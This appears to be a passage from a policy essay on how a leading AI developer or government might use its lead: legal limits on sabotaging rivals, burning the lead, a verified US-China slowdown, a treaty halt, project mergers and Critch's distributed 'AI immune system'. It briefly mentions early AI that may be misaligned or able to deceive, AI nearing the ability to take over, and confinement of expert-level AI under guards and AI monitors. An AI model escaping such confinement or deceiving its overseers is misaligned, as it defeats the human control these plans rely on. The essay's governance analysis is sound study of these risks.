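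Governments do stretch these rules. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, international lawyers soon reached a broad consensus that the attack went beyond self-defence, as Shany and Cohen reported in Just Security. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, replied that decades of Iranian aggression made it lawful self-defence of both the United States and Israel (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the Iranian threat was imminent because Israel was about to strike and Iran would then hit American bases. Lieblich calls this "double preemption" in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*. A government that accepted Rubio's reasoning could make almost any AI rival an imminent threat by letting an ally prepare to attack it.

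A treaty can make more actions lawful between the states that sign it, because they can consent in advance to action against themselves. *Article XII* also covers states that have not signed, and justifies action against them as self-defence, which it says "may require pre-emptive actions". Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Another treaty cannot loosen that condition for states that have not signed it, because the Charter takes precedence over its members' other agreements.

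A private company has even less legal freedom to act against its rivals. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into or damage other people's computers. It exempts authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not companies, even if their intentions are good. Most other countries have similar laws, so a company that sabotaged foreign rivals could face prosecution in several countries.

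Competition law restricts the gentler methods. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and regulators can block a company from buying its rivals. Safety is a weak defence in court. In 1978 a professional society told the Supreme Court that it had barred its engineers from competing on price because cheap engineering endangers the public. The court ruled against the society because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. However, American companies may lobby together for a law that restricts their competitors. A company that believes its rivals must stop can therefore ask a legislature to stop them, and the legislature decides whether to do so.

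Someone who expects extinction may reply that no law is worth dying for. That could justify breaking the law once, in an extreme case, but not people planning years ahead to break it when they had time to ask for a different law.

### A board, a government, an alliance or the world

A company board has the weakest claim to decide for everyone. Its shareholders or founders chose it, and the public cannot remove it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must weigh the public interest against profit. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for failing to.

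Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects even to a company head setting the speed of AI development. He was responding to Amodei's proposal in September that companies admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries agree on common rules, and governments coordinate with China. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that his company, Anthropic, is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and would benefit from every part of the plan. He expects Anthropic to revise any commitment that gets in its way. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it. He argues that evaluators paid by the industry would come to depend on it, and that evaluators paid much less than the company staff they work beside would soon apply for jobs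 at the company.

Karpf somewhat overstates how much Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Karpf also reports that Amodei wants the government to make testing and auditing mandatory. Karpf's main objection still holds. If a company head with a conscience and a commercial interest should not decide how fast his competitors move, he has even less right to decide whether they may exist.

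An elected government has a far better claim at home. It can ban large training runs by passing a law, which courts can review, and voters can replace the people who passed it. None of this gives it authority abroad. About 77 million people voted for President Trump in 2024, less than 1 per cent of the world's population. Brazilians and Nigerians have no vote in American elections, but they might lose their livelihoods or their hospitals' computers because of an American decision about AI. Americans can tell their government to defend them, but they cannot give it the right to govern everyone else, because they do not have that right themselves.

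A government that lets its companies take the risk is also deciding for people abroad who have no vote. If an American project escapes control, Brazilians die too, without having been consulted. Their lack of a vote is as strong an objection to American recklessness as to American enforcement. It is a reason to prefer whichever course gives people abroad some say and leaves them the most freedom to choose differently later.

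An alliance of democracies would represent more people, though still a minority of the world's population. Buchanan and Keohane see some advantages in such an alliance when the Security Council fails to stop a massacre, because democracies have a free press and a stronger commitment to human rights. But they are sceptical, because democratic leaders answer to their own citizens and "not to foreigners", and so may undervalue the harm they do abroad. China and Russia would also probably treat the alliance as a military threat, which could make other cooperation harder. Both objections are stronger for AI, because the people a humanitarian intervention is meant to help are usually desperate for it, whereas China would be losing a technology it expects its future to depend on.

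The Security Council already has the legal power to act for the world. It can declare something a threat to peace, order sanctions and authorise force, and every UN member has agreed to carry out its decisions. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The United States or China could therefore veto action against a leading project in its own country. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, because a single member can block action that the others rightly support. If each of the five permanent members independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a necessary halt, the chance that at least one blocks it is 41 per cent.

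Buchanan and Keohane conclude that the UN Security Council is legitimate but has no exclusive right to decide. It did little to stop the genocide in Rwanda, and when an institution keeps failing at its main purpose, others may try to build a better one. A leading project might use this argument if the council ignored AI. But their argument is for letting states create another institution with its own rules and accountability, so it doesn't extend to a single company or government with a very good AI.

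Scher and colleagues propose one alternative, a treaty run at first by a council of the United States and China. They argue that these countries matter most and that a small council can decide quickly. The council could also stop most of the projects that people worry about, with the consent of the governments that host them. But about four-fifths of humanity would start without a seat. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join partly through persuasion and partly under the threat of sanctions. If the same council reviewed attacks under *Article XII*, the United States and China would also judge their own attacks.

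Buchanan and Keohane suggest a way for fragile democracies to give more genuine consent to intervention. A democracy could sign a contract that authorises chosen countries to intervene if somebody overthrows its government by force, and a later legitimate government could cancel it. A country with large data centres could similarly agree in advance that named neighbours may inspect them, and shut them down if a training run passes a fixed limit. The country itself would then have given its neighbours the right to act. A right to cancel would be riskier in the AI case, because a government would be most tempted to use it just before breaking the limit. Requiring notice would help if the notice period were longer than the time needed to build the AI.

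## Other uses of a lead

A leading project that cannot or should not stop its rivals by force can use its lead in other ways. A company can slow down and spend the time on safety. A government can trade its lead for an agreement with its main rival. Projects can merge, and many institutions can share the work that a pivotal act would leave to one. Each of these plans needs a way to handle developers who refuse to take part.

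### Burning the lead

A company three months ahead of its nearest rival can pause for almost three months to work on safety and still finish first. People who study AI strategy call this burning the lead. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks such plans by how much political will they need. Strong international cooperation would give developers about ten years for safety work, and help from the American government alone would give them one to three. A leading company acting by itself would have two to nine months and would then hand the work over to AI, perhaps in a "janky" way.

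It is hard to know when a company should use up its lead on safety work. Safety researchers will get more done each month as AI speeds up their work, which is a reason to wait. But a company that waits will be handling more dangerous systems, and by then it may have lost its lead to a spy.

In his September essay, Amodei argues that the time for slowing down has come. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models go wrong in ways researchers can learn from. He wants companies to keep training models but take the time needed to align them, with outsiders checking that they do.

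His November essay turns this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over how fast the whole frontier advances. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

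Anthropic has taken two steps of this kind without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

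Forecasters expect these steps to gain little time. Lifland gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project's model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
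| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

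The delays are short because research continues. A company that postpones one training run can still run experiments, and a company that isn't yet allowed to use its newest model can use the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the first figure is a small underestimate. Even so, the delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. If each day of waiting produced about two days of delay, as in the 60-day case, a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months.

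Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right, though, the delay has shortened Anthropic's lead by only a few days. The delay may still be worthwhile even if it does little to slow the field, because six weeks of security work makes the weights harder to steal.

Outsiders also have trouble telling whether such a pause is real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a public deception. Evaluators inside the company could settle the question, which is a good reason to have them.

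A third reader explained why a company that worries about AI might still refuse to stop. Suppose it thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it finishes first and 60 per cent if a rival does. Dropping out would then lower the chance of a good outcome. But a limited pause that raised the first figure to 90 per cent would be worthwhile as long as the risk of losing first place was below one in three. This assumes that only the first system matters. If a careless project can still cause a catastrophe a year later, the leader has made its own AI safer but has not reduced that danger.

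A leader that uses up its lead can only hope that its rivals copy its safety practices. Amodei thinks they often do. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies soon take an interest in those practices. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also pulls its competitors towards superintelligence, and he considers even its safety practices woefully inadequate. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race by themselves, and want governments and other institutions to restrain everyone.

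A government could slow all of its own companies, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Amodei therefore combines pacing with export controls, which are a mild way to slow a rival without its agreement.

### Trading the lead for a deal

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends Plan A, in which the American government is the leading project and gives up its lead in exchange for a verified slowdown. In the plan, the United States and China reach the deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. This is a recommendation, not a forecast. Timewell, a Japanese business site, reports that the AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 per cent.

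In Aschenbrenner's plan, China accepts a deal once it sees that it is losing. Plan A relies on much the same fear of losing but offers China better terms. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the Plan A scenario, argues that an enforced tie would suit China because it is behind. The American lead must therefore be large enough for China to expect to lose, but small enough for American leaders to prefer a tie to a race.

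The two governments don't trust each other, so they begin with the chips. They take joint control of the supply of new ones and trace existing ones through sales records and electricity use. Plan A estimates that this tracing would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The governments then move the chips to licensed data centres, and each side can inspect the other's. The Baruch Plan would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working, whereas Plan A has both countries submit to inspection.

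The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, write that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it did.

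Companies would keep building AI, but under a capability limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts. Guards, inspectors and other AIs would keep these systems confined to secure data centres, where billions of copies would work on alignment. The governments would allow superintelligence only once they were very confident it would be safe.

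*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a world in which all AI research is public. Roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher could see and run any experiment that a researcher could run. If one country disliked what another was doing, the two could discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. Openness would also let dozens of companies catch up, so no single project could easily dominate the rest.

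Public research would also help cheats. Suppose China hides 1.5 per cent of the world's chips, and public research cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. In just under four years, the hidden chips could do what all the world's chips could do at the start. By the scenario's estimate, a secret project would need more than a decade to bring about an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage. That estimate is plausible only if research slows greatly under the deal, or if the open projects improve fast enough to stay ahead of the hidden one.

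### Hostages made of chips

To discourage cheating, each side would be able to destroy the computers the other had built since the deal began. 80,000 Hours describes two ways to arrange this. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's machines, or both could build their data centres where an attack need not start a war, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A government that broke the deal would then lose much of the compute it needed to benefit from breaking it.

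In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that deliberately vulnerable data centres invite sabotage, seizure or a hasty strike after a false alarm. He points out that nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that survive an attack, while the data centres would be valuable and exposed. He also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land, although either could refuse to host a data centre or seize one.

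This objection can be partly answered. A country's kill switch would still work on an attacker's data centres after the country had lost its own, so a first strike would not make the attacker safe unless it could also disable the switches on its own machines. Inspectors would have to keep checking that it couldn't. False alarms are harder to deal with. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, AI does most white-collar work and funds everyone's income. Destroying a rival's compute might then ruin its economy and provoke the same attack in return, so a government might hesitate to do it even after a clear breach. A threat made earlier would be more believable but would threaten less damage.

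### A halt instead

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. It would ban the largest training runs, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and allow smaller ones without permission. Countries could keep using existing AI and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The treaty would also restrict the research that Plan A publishes. Scher and his colleagues dislike banning research but see no alternative, because better methods would gradually make the limits on chips useless. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of progress in compute. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence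 work. This would be far less intrusive than searching every home computer, but governments would still be watching scientists who had done nothing wrong.

Both plans leave time for alignment, but they differ on whether advanced AI should help with it. Scher and colleagues warn that early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may be misaligned, and call relying on them an irresponsible gamble. Supporters of Plan A fear that the deal will collapse before people can solve alignment without AI's help. An earlier international deal, the New START nuclear treaty, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

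One of Plan A's authors puts the chance that such a deal collapses or loses much of its effect within five years at 35 to 40 per cent. If the next five years were equally risky, the deal would have only about a 40 per cent chance of lasting ten. After a failed halt, governments would have roughly the AI they started with. After a failed Plan A, they would have better alignment research, but also AI much closer to being able to take over. People who expect agreements to break have more reason to favour Plan A, and people who doubt that anyone could control expert-level AI have more reason to favour the halt. (Lifland prefers Plan A but would negotiate for either.)

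### Governments that refuse

Neither plan works without China's cooperation, and its advisers have shown little support. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "Development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he wanted rules to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. Experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, see both sides of the American debate as trying to contain China.

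They were reacting to American proposals that kept the American lead, whereas Plan A would give it up. The two governments have also taken a small step together. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, and China's advisers may object to a slowdown on any terms. In that case, Lifland would fall back on something like Plan B, which includes sabotage.

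An agreement between the two powers would not bind anyone else. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They propose first denying outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment, then imposing sanctions, and finally disrupting any project that continued. Plan A offers other countries data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, but gives them little voting power.

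Under a treaty, the leader therefore no longer has to stop its strongest rival, which has agreed to stop itself, and the two can act together against much weaker rivals. That makes war less likely and the use of force easier to justify. Still, a government that never signed would face a ban imposed by the two countries that reached the frontier first.

### Joining forces

A company that is behind can stop racing and help the leader instead. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A leader doesn't need the power to stop a rival that keeps such a promise.

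OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still competing in late 2026, so OpenAI had not yet acted on the promise. The wording lets OpenAI decide whether a rival is close enough, is careful enough and has the right values. OpenAI was a small non-profit when it made the promise, and it now has investors who would lose a great deal if the company kept it.

The promise would work best with one clear leader that its rivals trusted. The top American companies are so close that each can expect to take the lead soon. They also don't trust one another much. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that neither company was acting responsibly. Anyone at either company who agreed with him would think that no project met the Charter's conditions.

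Governments could merge projects even if the companies don't yet trust one another. A leader can share control before everyone agrees, as happened with Intelsat, Forethought's model for an international project. Its members signed interim agreements in 1964, launched their first satellite within a year, and settled the permanent rules later. When those rules took effect in 1973, Intelsat had about 80 member countries, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on its board.

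An AI project built this way could start with the few countries that control the chip supply chain, pool their compute and admit other countries over time. It would need a long enough lead to merge rival companies' staff and systems, which might slow the companies' work at first. The interim rules also matter more for AI, because if the project built superintelligence in its third year, a permanent constitution planned for its ninth could come too late to limit the members that controlled it.

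The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 founded its own network, Intersputnik, with eight allies. Two satellite systems could operate side by side without much danger, but a country that stayed out of the AI project and built its own superintelligence might endanger everyone. The members would therefore have to bargain with it, try to stop it or rely on defence.

### Spreading the work

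Critch suggests not relying on a single actor. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down computers that appear to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but what he calls a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed a part of it.

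He accepts Yudkowsky's argument that no weak act would be enough, but concludes that no single AI or institution should do the whole job. A process can go forward piece by piece, so it should cause less alarm than he expects from a company planning to act alone.

Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounds less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused monitoring. A world government with such powers might not stay friendly to its citizens. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank that such things are scary.

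Other readers found practical problems. One asked what would happen if a system in the United States believed that a rogue AI was running in China. Another argued that software able to recognise rogue AI would have to be so complicated that a superhuman hacker could probably break into it.

Critch had set aside whether his example would work, and says only that a shared process would be safer and more practical than a single act. His reply is still incomplete, because dividing up the work does not solve the problem of a country that declines its part. If 20 countries each had an independent 90 per cent chance of installing the devices, there would be only a 12 per cent chance that all 20 did so, and a rogue AI would look for the countries without them. Partial coverage could still help, particularly if the countries with most of the compute took part. A shared process also does not require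 a lead, but it takes years, and a leading project in the middle of an intelligence explosion may have only months.

### Speed, force, power and trust

The table sets these courses beside prevention by a single leader.

| Course | Speed | Answer to a rival who refuses | Who gains power | Whom others must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention by one leader | Weeks or months, once its AI is ready | Sabotage or force | The leader | The leader and its AI |
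| Burning the lead | Can start at once | None | Nobody in particular | The leader, to use the time well |
| Plan A | One or two years to develop the monitoring, plus negotiations | Destroying compute, and joint pressure on outsiders | Many companies, under two governments | Inspectors and their equipment |
| The proposed halt | In stages | Chip controls, sanctions, then force | The two governments on its council | Inspectors and intelligence agencies |
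| The Charter's promise | As soon as a follower gives way | None | The project that receives help | The leading company |
| An Intelsat-style project | Months or years to merge | Left open | The founding members | The other members |
| A pivotal process | Years | Left to each country | Whoever runs the enforcement | Many institutions, and their detectors |

The clearest advantage of prevention by one leader is speed, but it is fast only once the leader has won the race to advanced AI. The leader could slow down, open its data centres or start negotiating today. These plans take longer to work, so a leader that puts them off until its AI is ready may have time only for force.

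A leader can combine some of these options. Lifland, for example, wants a pause partly to show China that the United States is serious before they negotiate. The order matters because some steps are much harder to reverse than others. A company can end a pause whenever it likes, having lost only time, but a government that has published its research and let dozens of companies catch up no longer has the lead it would need to stop rivals on its own. Giving up that lead may be the part of the offer that most convinces a rival who doubts American promises.
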